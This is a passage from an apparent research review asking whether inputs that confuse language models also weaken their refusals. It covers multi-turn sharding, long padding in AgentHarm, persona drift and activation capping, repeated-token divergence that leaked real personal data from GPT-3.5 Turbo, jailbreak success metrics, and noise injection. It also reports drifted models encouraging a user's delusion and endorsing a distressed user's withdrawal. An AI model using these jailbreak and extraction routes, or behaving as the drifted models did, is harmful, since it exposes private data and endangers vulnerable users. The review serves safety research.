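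These findings weaken the argument from VCD that hallucination and jailbreaks share a cause. If VCD does not specifically repair hallucination, its effect on jailbreaks cannot show that repairing hallucination restores refusals. However, the findings do not explain the fall to 25.2%. Choosing the most probable token can prevent harmful answers that arise from unlucky sampling, and Qi and colleagues showed that varying the sampling settings alone can draw harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. But an attack that succeeds 74.8% of the time probably makes compliance the most likely continuation for many prompts, and choosing tokens more predictably would then preserve that compliance. VCD may instead change how the model reads the image that carries the attack. OPERA, which the two critiques do not cover, had similar effects on jailbreaks.

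A single level of caution also does not explain results on other models. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that making language models more factually accurate often weakened their refusals. If one setting controlled both, accuracy and refusal should have risen together, as they did in Jin and colleagues' experiments. Whether the two rise together seems to depend on the model and the method used to improve it.

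The cross-effects are at best indirect evidence that confusion weakens safety behaviour. Jin and colleagues applied remedies and found that both problems shrank, but they did not induce a hallucination and then test whether the model still refused a plain harmful request. A remedy can reduce two failures even if neither causes the other.

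## Experiments that confuse models through what they read

Ordinary input, such as an instruction spread over several messages or a task followed by a very long text, can confuse a language model. One very large experiment with such input measured only competence. A smaller one also measured refusals, which rose in one model and fell in another.

### Losing the task over several messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks that models do well when the user gives all the instructions at once, and split the instructions into "shards" spread over a conversation. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. Another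 language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per message.

The researchers tested 15 models current in early 2025, from the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 600 instructions for writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They ran each instruction ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instructions arrived in pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct database queries 97.3% of the time when given the complete instruction and 43.8% of the time when it was split into pieces. The average loss was 39% of the original score. The paper also reports a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative loss of only about 28%, so the two summaries must average the results differently.

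As a control, the researchers joined the shards into one message as a list, and models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average. The rewording therefore caused little of the loss, most of which came from receiving the information gradually.

The loss also varied from run to run. Laban and Hayashi define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Sharding reduced aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. A model could often still do the task, but its success in a given conversation depended largely on chance.

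Much of the trouble seems to come from the model's own early answers. With only the first shard, models tended to guess the missing details and attempt a full solution. Those guesses stayed in the conversation, and the models kept relying on them after the user had supplied the real details. As with the invented sixth paragraph, the model treats something it made up as part of what the user wanted. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

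Reminders helped, as expected if the models had lost track of their instructions. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in sharded conversations, 76.6% when a final message restated everything the user had said, and 93.0% when it received the original instruction all at once. Earlier mistakes apparently still lowered its score somewhat even after the full instructions were restated.

None of this measures safety, because the tasks were harmless and gave the models no reason to refuse. But the design would suit a safety test very well, because the same sharded instruction leads a model astray in some runs and not in others. An experimenter could end every conversation with the same harmful request and compare refusals between the two groups of runs. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lead the models astray.

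### Long inputs and unstable refusals

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured competence and refusals together. The researchers used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful tasks requiring several tool calls, along with harmless tasks for comparison. The tools are simulated, so the agent's actions have no real effects. The researchers chose the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main experiment, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

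The score for harmful tasks depended on a checklist, which included items such as whether the agent called all the necessary tools in the right order. A language model separately judged whether the agent had refused. The four models responded very differently.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks | Performance on harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% | Fell to about a third |
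| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero | Fell severely |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points | Rose up to 50,000 tokens, then returned to about its starting level |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried | Low from the start, then slightly lower |

The paper's abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's final refusal rate as about 10%, but its results section describes the rate as half the original, which would be about 40%. Either way, Grok 4 Fast's rate fell, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose at the same length. This is evidence against the idea that confusion generally weakens refusals, but it may still do so in some models, depending on how their developers trained them.

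Fewer refusals did not mean more harm. A rough way to combine the two measurements is

harmful work completed ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × competence,

where performance on harmless tasks can stand in for competence. For GPT-4.1-nano, this gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens of it. The predicted fall to about a third agrees with the fall that Hadeliya and colleagues observed, so the rise in refusals and the loss of competence together seem to account for it. Grok 4 Fast had almost no competence left at that length, and refusing less often could not make it more dangerous.

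The formula also implies that confusion increases harm only if the share of harmful requests a model complies with grows by a larger factor than its competence shrinks. If competence fell by 39%, as in the sharded conversations, a model that had complied with 5% of harmful requests would have to comply with more than about 8.2% to complete more harmful work than before.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 showed signs of this. With moderate padding, its score on harmful tasks rose and its refusals dipped, while it remained fairly competent on harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the dip in refusals may explain the rise. The effect was small and appeared in one model, so it is only a reason to look more closely at moderate disturbances. Grok 4 Fast's refusals also began to decline at about 5,000 tokens, long before its competence collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000, but its score on harmful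 tasks stayed close to the unpadded level until the collapse.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret even when they rise. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals. An agent that can no longer find its task may say it cannot help, and a judge may count this as a refusal. The researchers also reached the models through outside providers, whose own filters might have blocked some requests.

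The effects of padding type and position give some evidence that the models were losing track of their instructions. GPT-4.1-nano performed best with fiction unrelated to the task and worst with a collection of other task descriptions, apparently because competing instructions confused it more than random tokens did. Placing random padding before the task slowed the decline in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that the models find it harder to attend to an instruction when a long stretch of text separates it from the point where they have to act. These comparisons used scores on harmful tasks, which show how padding affected the agents' capability but give little evidence about its effect on their willingness to refuse.

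### Drift away from the assistant persona

Long conversations can also change a model's behaviour without making it lose track of the task. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text by many kinds of speaker, and later training makes it write as one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

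They instructed each model to play 275 characters, ranging from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and prophets. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. The researchers kept those in which a judge found that the model had taken on the role, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers. They did the same for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

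v = average activation as the assistant − average activation in the other roles.

They locate a new answer on the axis by projecting its average activation *h* onto *v*. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far *h* extends in the direction of *v*. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its usual state as an assistant. Drift is a fall in this value during a conversation.

#### Which conversations cause drift

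Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted much further when a user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether the model was conscious. This happened in all three tested models, regardless of which of three other models played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

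The researchers then tested whether drift predicts harmful answers. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by asking the models to play various roles, and followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The further the opening answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the next answer was harmful. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Distance was not the only factor, since models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, even though both roles lie at a similar distance from the assistant.

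#### What happens when drift is limited

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum value τ for the projection. At each chosen layer, it changes the activation as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Suppose *v* has length one and τ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is zero and the activation stays the same. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* to the activation and raises the projection to 5. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections across their recorded answers, which is close to the average for the ordinary assistant. They capped activations in eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama.

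Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction was measured on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply, not on conversations that drifted on their own. These jailbreaks had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time on the three uncapped models. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by their results on the same tests, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

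The evidence on natural drift consists of individual conversations that the researchers replayed with capping. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen drifted and encouraged the belief, even after the user mentioned worried relatives, but it responded more cautiously with capping. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's withdrawal from life and failed to recognise an emergency. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These examples show that capping can help, but they don't measure how often it does.

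Researchers also have to calibrate the measure to the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary answers in another language fall below the English threshold, the cap would alter them even though the model had not drifted, and a monitor using that threshold would raise false alarms.

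#### Is drift a form of confusion?

A model that has drifted may produce false statements about what it is. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen away from the assistant end, its output often included hallucinated claims about itself, such as a birthplace or years of professional experience. Steering in the same direction slightly increased the success of role-play jailbreaks and, at high strengths, reduced output quality.

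The conversations fit a change of character better than gradual confusion, which should make a model's position depend heavily on what had gone before. The user's latest message alone predicted much of the variation in where the next answer would fall (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but very little of the change from the previous answer (R² of 0.10). The latest message reflects the earlier conversation, though, so the history may still matter indirectly. In one example, Qwen had accepted the role of a broker in insider trading and was consistently answering unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the assistant range and refused the next harmful question in half of the runs, although nobody had reminded it of its original instructions.

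The difference between angels and demons supports the same conclusion, because it shows that a role's effect depends on its content. The drifting models also followed their users' concerns closely, and their harmful replies went along with what the users seemed to want. This looks more like over-compliance (satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety) than like losing track of the task.

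Drift is therefore mainly an alternative to confusion as an explanation for safety failures in long conversations. Lu and colleagues did not test whether drifting models could still state their task or answer questions about earlier messages, so drift and confusion may sometimes occur together. They also cite work by Li and colleagues on a failure much closer to confusion, in which models abandoned a persona set by their initial instructions because they attended less and less to those instructions. An experimenter who uses long conversations to confuse a model could also record its position on the axis and check whether it refuses less often when that position stays the same.

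Lu and colleagues also found almost the same main dimensions of character in the base version of Gemma as in the assistant. A confused model that leaves the assistant persona therefore need not revert to its base model. It can take up another character available from pre-training while still taking turns and answering questions as later training taught it to do.

### Harmful-looking answers that are of no use

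The main objection to studies that treat every response without a refusal as a successful jailbreak is that the responses may be worthless. Several groups have tried to measure how often this happens, and their methods give much lower success rates than searching for refusals does.

Souly and colleagues, whose StrongREJECT benchmark scores willingness and competence together, ask a language model to judge three things about each answer. They combine the results as

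score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The first term is zero for a refusal, and the other two ratings run from zero to one. A vague answer that isn't a refusal, with ratings of 0.2 and 0.3, therefore scores only 0.25. To compare the scores with human judgement, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 answers on the same scale. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.484 on average, almost half the scale, while StrongREJECT's scoring overestimated it by only 0.012.

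Souly and colleagues separated willingness from competence by applying 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests. A jailbreak cannot make such a model more willing, so any change in its score must come from a change in competence. The jailbreaks that most often overcame refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores, as well as GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. Running the same test with confusing inputs would show how much competence the model keeps after each one.

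Mei and colleagues check answers in more detail with BabyBLUE. They describe several ways an apparent jailbreak can be a hallucination. The answer may argue against the harmful request, change the subject, give wrong instructions or make no sense. BabyBLUE first uses a classifier and a language model to check whether the answer looks harmful, then tests whether it is coherent and uses the details in the prompt. Depending on the request, the last stage runs code in an isolated environment, compares technical claims with reference answers from experts, or measures how abusive the text is.

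The table gives success rates on the 100 prompts that Mei and colleagues added to an existing benchmark. The AdvBench method checks for refusal phrases, and the HarmBench method uses a trained classifier. PAIR rewrites requests in fluent language, while GCG-M and PEZ add garbled text.

| Input and model | AdvBench | HarmBench | BabyBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, Vicuna-7B | 34% | 12% | 10% |
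| Plain request, Mistral-7B | 36% | 15% | 15% |
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 74% | 50% | 28% |
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 70% | 47% | 31% |
| GCG-M, Vicuna-7B | 77% | 58% | 27% |
| GCG-M, Mistral-7B | 70% | 57% | 31% |
| PEZ, Vicuna-7B | 78% | 65% | 23% |
| PEZ, Mistral-7B | 76% | 50% | 20% |

BabyBLUE also accepts 83% to 100% of HarmBench successes from plain requests, 56% to 66% from PAIR, 47% to 54% from GCG-M and 35% to 40% from PEZ. The more an input departs from normal language, the more of its apparent successes seem to be false. The figures for plain requests are based on only 10 to 15 answers per model, so they are imprecise.

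BabyBLUE also makes mistakes. In a sample of 200 answers reviewed by human experts, it wrongly labelled 11 of the 110 harmless answers as harmful, compared with 40 for HarmBench and 55 for AdvBench. BabyBLUE and HarmBench each detected about three-quarters of the harmful answers. At these error rates, if only 5% of a model's answers were harmful, BabyBLUE would label about 13% as harmful and HarmBench about 38%.

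#### The jailbreak tax

Judging dangerous answers requires expertise, and ordinary models refuse to show how well they could have answered. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They taught models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, applied jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were correct. They define the jailbreak tax as

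tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

and count only answers that are not refusals when they calculate accuracy after the jailbreak. A model that used to answer 90% of questions correctly and now answers 45% correctly pays a tax of 50%.

In another version, they left the model's own safety training in place and reworded arithmetic problems to mention bombs and similar subjects. Because the strange wording alone could have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept a problem only if the model could solve its harmless version.

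Attacks with similar success at overcoming refusals differed greatly in how much they reduced the models' accuracy. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced it very little. Some attacks that substantially rewrote the request reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that the models' abilities mostly survived the training to refuse, since the best attacks recovered them almost completely.

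### Why the objection weighs more heavily on confusion

Direct attacks can leave a model fully competent, but a disturbance that makes it lose track of its task is likely to disrupt its answer as well as its refusal.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows the difference in tests of eight attacks on three small models, with 50 harmful requests each. Requests translated into languages with little training text counted as successes in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, but in only 2.7% under StrongREJECT's criteria. For persuasion, which leaves the task intact, the rate fell much less, from 62% to 52.7%. The exact rates are uncertain because the stricter judge was a different model from the one Souly and colleagues had validated, but a reading of the answers supports the general result. In 31 of 50 answers, Vicuna-7B had just translated the request back into English.

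Those 31 answers count as confusion here because the model mistook its task. It gave no harmful help, and might have refused if it had recognised the request. A study that confuses a model and then counts missing refusals could find a large effect made up mostly of such answers.

The objection is weaker if confusion affects only some of what the model has read. Laban and Hayashi found that models give too little weight to messages in the middle of a conversation. If a user sets a limit there and makes a complete request at the end, the model could overlook the limit and still carry out the request well. This would weaken safety behaviour without much loss of competence. Researchers could test for it by varying where the limit appears while keeping the final request the same.

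Unreliability matters as well. The sharded conversations reduced the models' best results much less than their average results, so a person who tried repeatedly might still obtain a good answer. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

At a 1% success rate, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. This helps only someone who can recognise the correct answer among many wrong ones, which is difficult when the subject requires expertise.

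Repeated attempts can also succeed without confusing the model. In the same benchmarking study, the researchers sent Llama 2-7B-Chat each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording. Under StrongREJECT's criteria, half of the requests produced at least one apparently harmful answer. A fair comparison must therefore use the same number of attempts with and without confusion.

### Harms that do not depend on a correct answer

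The objection applies to information that is useful to an attacker only if it is correct. Offensive text can hurt the people who read it even if it is false or incoherent. BabyBLUE therefore scores answers to harassment requests by how abusive they are, without checking their facts. Some of the worst replies in Lu and colleagues' conversations gave no instructions but did harm by encouraging vulnerable users to withdraw from other people, which a test of factual accuracy would have missed.

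Leaked data is a partial exception. Researchers still have to check whether the data are real, because an invented telephone number reveals nothing about the person it supposedly belongs to. If they are real, the quality of the rest of the answer does not matter. A page of text unrelated to the task still violates someone's privacy if it contains that person's address.

A confused agent can do damage without helping anyone, for example by deleting the wrong files. AgentHarm would give such an agent a low score because its checklist rewards using the right tools in the right order, so its scores measure help to an attacker better than they measure accidental damage. Refusals also offer incomplete protection. Hadeliya and colleagues found that in a small percentage of refused tasks, agents refused only after they had started work, when they may already have collected information or called outside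 services.

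## How long repetition makes a model lose its instructions

Researchers have traced the effects of long repetition inside a language model further than those of any other ordinary input that can confuse it. After a word has been repeated hundreds of times, many models stop doing the task and produce unrelated text, a failure that researchers call divergence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that repetition made a production chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, diverge and emit passages of its training data. They informed OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Around that time, OpenAI began to block prompts that repeated a single token, according to Breitenbach and Wood's *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), an account of security research at Dropbox. Dropbox reported gaps in the filter in January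 2024, and within days OpenAI had extended it to longer repeated strings. OpenAI also limited how long a request could run.

A filter of this kind leaves the model unchanged. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' post about their work, distinguishes an exploit, which a filter can block, from the underlying vulnerability. Here the vulnerability is that the model has memorised training text and can diverge, and other exploits might still take advantage of it. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which reports tests from August and September 2025, concludes that extraction of training data remains a risk despite safeguards in the models and the systems around them.

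Nasr and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suspected that repetition has an effect similar to that of the special marker developers put between documents in pre-training data. Each pre-training example joins many documents, so a model learns to disregard what came before the marker. In LLaMA-7B, a small open model, they found that some of the numbers computed for a repeated token became very similar to those for the marker that opens a text, which did not happen with ordinary text. LLaMA-7B also diverged from its task under repetition, but it did not emit training data.

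### The attention sink

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the similarity to a mechanism that models use in ordinary text. To follow it, one needs a little more detail about attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, which are all lists of numbers. The share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j* is

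A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum runs over position *i* and all earlier positions. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its share.

A head's attention shares add up to one, so it must attend to something even when no token is useful to it. Models tend to put this attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token means. This token is called an attention sink, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it sometimes receives 20% to 50% of the total attention. It is usually a marker with no content. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that the first token can never receive information from other tokens through attention, because nothing comes before it. The sink may be useful, since attention that goes to it does not mix the other tokens together.

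Yona and colleagues found that the sink in LLaMA-2-7B forms in stages, starting when the first attention layer marks the first token. The layer's heads favour tokens that differ from the current one, but the first token can only attend to itself. This gives it a distinctive activation, which a single neuron can separate perfectly from those of later tokens. The layer is therefore detecting a token with no different token before it, which in ordinary text is the first.

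A few neurons in the next layer's MLP, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, respond to the mark by adding very large numbers to the token's activation. From then on, the token's activation is far larger than those of the tokens around it, and later layers attend heavily to that token.

Repetition disrupts the marking stage. An attention head that favours tokens different from the current one has mostly copies to attend to, and attending to a copy gives almost the same result as the token attending to itself. The few different tokens before the repeats each still score higher than a copy, but enough copies outweigh them. The layer then marks each repeated token as if it stood alone, which activates the sink neurons. In later layers, the repeats receive about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence.

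### Why the repeats come to resemble a token on its own

Yona and colleagues support this account with a theorem about a text that has a fixed number of opening tokens, such as an instruction, followed by *n* copies of a token *x*. As *n* grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of *x* with nothing before it, so the instruction's effect on that representation approaches zero.

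In a simplified case, suppose a prompt contains a 20-token instruction and n other tokens, and every token gets an equal attention score. The instruction then receives about 20 / (20 + n) of the attention from the last position.

| Copies of the repeated token | Share for the 20 instruction tokens | Share for the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
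| 4,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

A thousand words of a novel would dilute the instruction as much as the repeated token does, but the other 98% of the attention would be spread over many different values, so the result would depend on what the passage contains. When the text is copies of one token, those values are all the same, and their mixture is the value of that token, which is also what a head would produce if the token stood alone.

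Real attention scores are not equal, and a model can give instructions extra weight. If each instruction token counted 50 times as much as a copy, the instruction would still receive half of the attention beside 1,000 copies and 20% beside 4,000. But the scores in a given model have an upper limit, so no fixed advantage can keep up with an ever longer run of copies. For one layer, the proof bounds the remaining difference between the two representations, before the MLP, by

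2rk exp(δ) / n,

where *k* is the number of opening tokens, *r* is the greatest length of any value vector and δ depends on how far the scores can differ.

The bound shrinks to zero as copies are added, but it gives little indication of how many copies a real model can tolerate. With δ = 5 and 20 instruction tokens, the corresponding limit on the instruction's share of attention stays at or above 100% until there are nearly 3,000 copies. The proof is also less rigorous than it should be in going from one layer to many. It treats each layer's output at the last position as depending only on that position in the previous layer, but attention also reads the early copies, which have not yet converged. The conclusion probably still holds, because the early copies' share of attention shrinks too.

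In LLaMA-2-7B, Yona and colleagues found that after a short prefix and 500 copies of a token, the output of the first attention layer was already close to its output for that token alone. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) independently supports this with results from Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. When the input was one repeated token, the size and spread of the activations became nearly uniform across positions, so every position behaved like an attention sink.

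The theorem assumes that information about position enters only through the queries and keys, as it does in the models that Yona and colleagues tested. But GPT2-XL, an older model, adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that GPT2-XL keeps its sink on the first token even when all the tokens are identical. When the researchers swapped the first position's vector with another position's, the sink moved to that other position. A model with such vectors can identify the first position directly, without relying on the first token having no tokens before it.

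### How strong the evidence for the circuit is

To find the sink neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they added to the activation of the opening marker, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. The large activations shrank on both the opening marker and the repeated tokens, which is good causal evidence that the same neurons produce the large activations in both places. The researchers repeated the test on three other models.

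| Model | Type | Copies needed to produce a sink | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | Base model | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Base model | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Assistant | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Assistant | 1,200 | 2 |

The later stages of the circuit appear in several models, but the first attention layer's behaviour was specific to LLaMA-2. Even in that model, some tokens produced no attention sink no matter how often the test repeated them, and Yona and colleagues do not know why.

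The evidence for the last step, from the sink to the divergent text, is weaker. The researchers show individual outputs but do not measure how often a model diverges with and without the active neurons. They also do not explain how a sink leads to leaked training data. Their example from Pythia-12B, a model with public training data, is a paraphrase of a web page in that data. Nasr and colleagues used a much stricter standard, counting only exact copies of at least 50 tokens.

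Newer models may not share the whole circuit. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the first token's activation becomes very large, which fits the account for LLaMA-2. But in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) attribute the link between large activations and sinks largely to where a model rescales its activations, a common design choice. When they changed this, the two no longer occurred together. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a modified design that cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but still left about 30% of attention on the first token. In such a model, sink neurons like those in LLaMA-2 might be absent or matter much less.

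Current models still have difficulty with repetitive text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that leading models copied long strings less accurately as length increased, and did especially badly when the strings contained many repeated parts. The tests measured only accuracy, and the weakness may be unrelated to attention sinks.

### A patch for the sink neurons

Setting the sink neurons to zero everywhere would also remove the ordinary sink on the first token, which fluent text seems to depend on. Yona and colleagues therefore wrote a narrower patch. While the model reads a prompt, the patch records a sink neuron's value at the second token, where a sink does not normally form. It then overwrites the neuron's value with the recorded one at every later position in the prompt and at each token the model generates. The first token keeps its large activation, but no later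 token can get one from that neuron.

The researchers report that this prevents divergence and give examples from LLaMA-1, but no success rate. They also measured how it affects scores on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
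| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC (science questions) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, and most of them are for the two base models. Mistral, the only assistant in the table, lost a little on every test. Mistral and LLaMA-1 each lost the most on TruthfulQA, which is a concern because the repair might one day be used to reduce confusion. The differences are small, so chance could explain some of them.

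The patch also cannot undo the dilution that the theorem describes. Suppose the sink neurons make each of 1,000 copies attract ten times as much attention as an instruction token. The 20 instruction tokens then receive 0.2% of attention. Removing the extra weight raises their share to 2%, far below the 50% they had with 20 copies. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the patch does not fully remove the weakness, which comes from the way these models process text. They did not test whether the patch restores enough attention for a model to follow a complicated instruction.

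### From lost instructions to lost refusals

Neither team measured whether repetition makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues counted copied training text, while Yona and colleagues measured activations and scores on ordinary tests. On a poster about their work, Yona and colleagues write that the repetition task "breaks instruction-following", which is a claim about competence. Their main example, LLaMA-2-7B, is a base model without safety training. They also located sink neurons in two assistants but gave neither a harmful request.

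The leaked data are the best evidence that repetition can defeat a safeguard. Nasr and colleagues checked the personal information that GPT-3.5 Turbo emitted against a large collection of web text. Of the outputs that seemed to contain such information, 85.8% contained real details. In normal use, the model usually withheld this material. When the researchers gave it the openings of 1,000 texts that it had emitted while diverging, it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly only 3.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a related OpenAI model without conversational training.

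It is less clear whether the model lost a limit it had been keeping. An assistant trained for conversation tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it, and this habit alone would hide much of what it has memorised. Nasr and colleagues describe divergence as a return to base-model behaviour, which would remove the habit. Nobody had asked the model for the personal details, so it had no harmful request to refuse. The leak shows that a model that looks safe can do harm once it loses its task, but it does not show how losing the task affects refusals.

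Refusals should also withstand repetition better than instructions do. An instruction in the prompt affects later tokens only through attention, whereas a refusal learned in safety training depends on the weights, which repetition does not change. Repetition should therefore most threaten limits that exist only in the prompt, such as a company's rule that its assistant must not discuss customers' accounts. A learned refusal could still fail if it depends on signals that repetition obscures, such as the markers that show whose turn it is.

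The dilution applies to everything before the repeats. A harmful request placed there is diluted along with the instructions, so the model is likely to produce unrelated text. The theorem gives no reason to expect a model to lose whatever supports its refusal but keep the request.

The closest measurements of refusals come from Hadeliya and colleagues' tests with long padding, which did not isolate the effect of repetition. The sink circuit would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could give Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B-Instruct the same harmful requests with repeated tokens that produce a sink and, as a control, with an equal number that do not. If refusals fell only with a sink, and recovered when the patch was applied, the circuit would be a likely cause. The experiment would also need harmless requests, because a model may refuse those too, as Hadeliya and colleagues note of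 Grok 4 Fast.

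## Experiments that add disturbance inside the model

Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and add random numbers to the model's activations while it runs. Random numbers contain no instruction, argument or disguise, so if the model stops refusing, the usual explanations for direct attacks don't apply. Long or repetitive prompts change both the text the model reads and its internal state, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

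The experimenter can also increase the disturbance in small steps and look for a range in which the model stops refusing but remains competent. But ordinary users can only type text, so a model could fail this test and still refuse reliably whatever a user writes.

### Noise in every layer

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. At each layer, the activations *A* became

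A′ = A + ε, with each entry of ε drawn from N(0, σ²),

where σ sets the strength of the noise. They drew new noise every time the model ran, so the disturbance changed from one generated token to the next. Earlier studies had suggested that noise disrupts behaviour learned late in training more than abilities from pre-training, and they expected refusals to be fragile for this reason.

They gave the models harmful instructions that usually produce refusals, then used Llama Guard 2, an automatic safety classifier, to label the answers as safe or unsafe. They ran 12 trials at each noise level. The table shows each model's highest average rate of unsafe answers.

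| Model | Unsafe answers without noise | Highest rate with noise | σ at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 5% | 31% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 6% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 27B IT | 2% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 31% | 0.0095 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 12% | 26% | 0.00325 |
| Yi 1.5 6B Chat | 30% | 35% | 0.009 |

The paper's abstract describes the increase as "up to 27%", which must mean percentage points. The rate for Gemma 2B IT rose from 5% to 31.4%, an increase of 26.4 points, whereas a relative increase of 27% would have raised it only to about 6.4%. For the two Llama models, the detailed results show a larger rise of about 30 points at the strongest noise.

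The values of σ are hard to compare between models because Shahani and Scheutz did not scale the noise to the size of each model's activations. Gemma-2 27B still wrote readable text at a σ more than a hundred times the highest used on Llama-3 8B. Shahani and Scheutz describe Gemma-2 27B as more robust, but it may have tolerated more noise because its activations are much larger.

#### Exceptions and weaknesses

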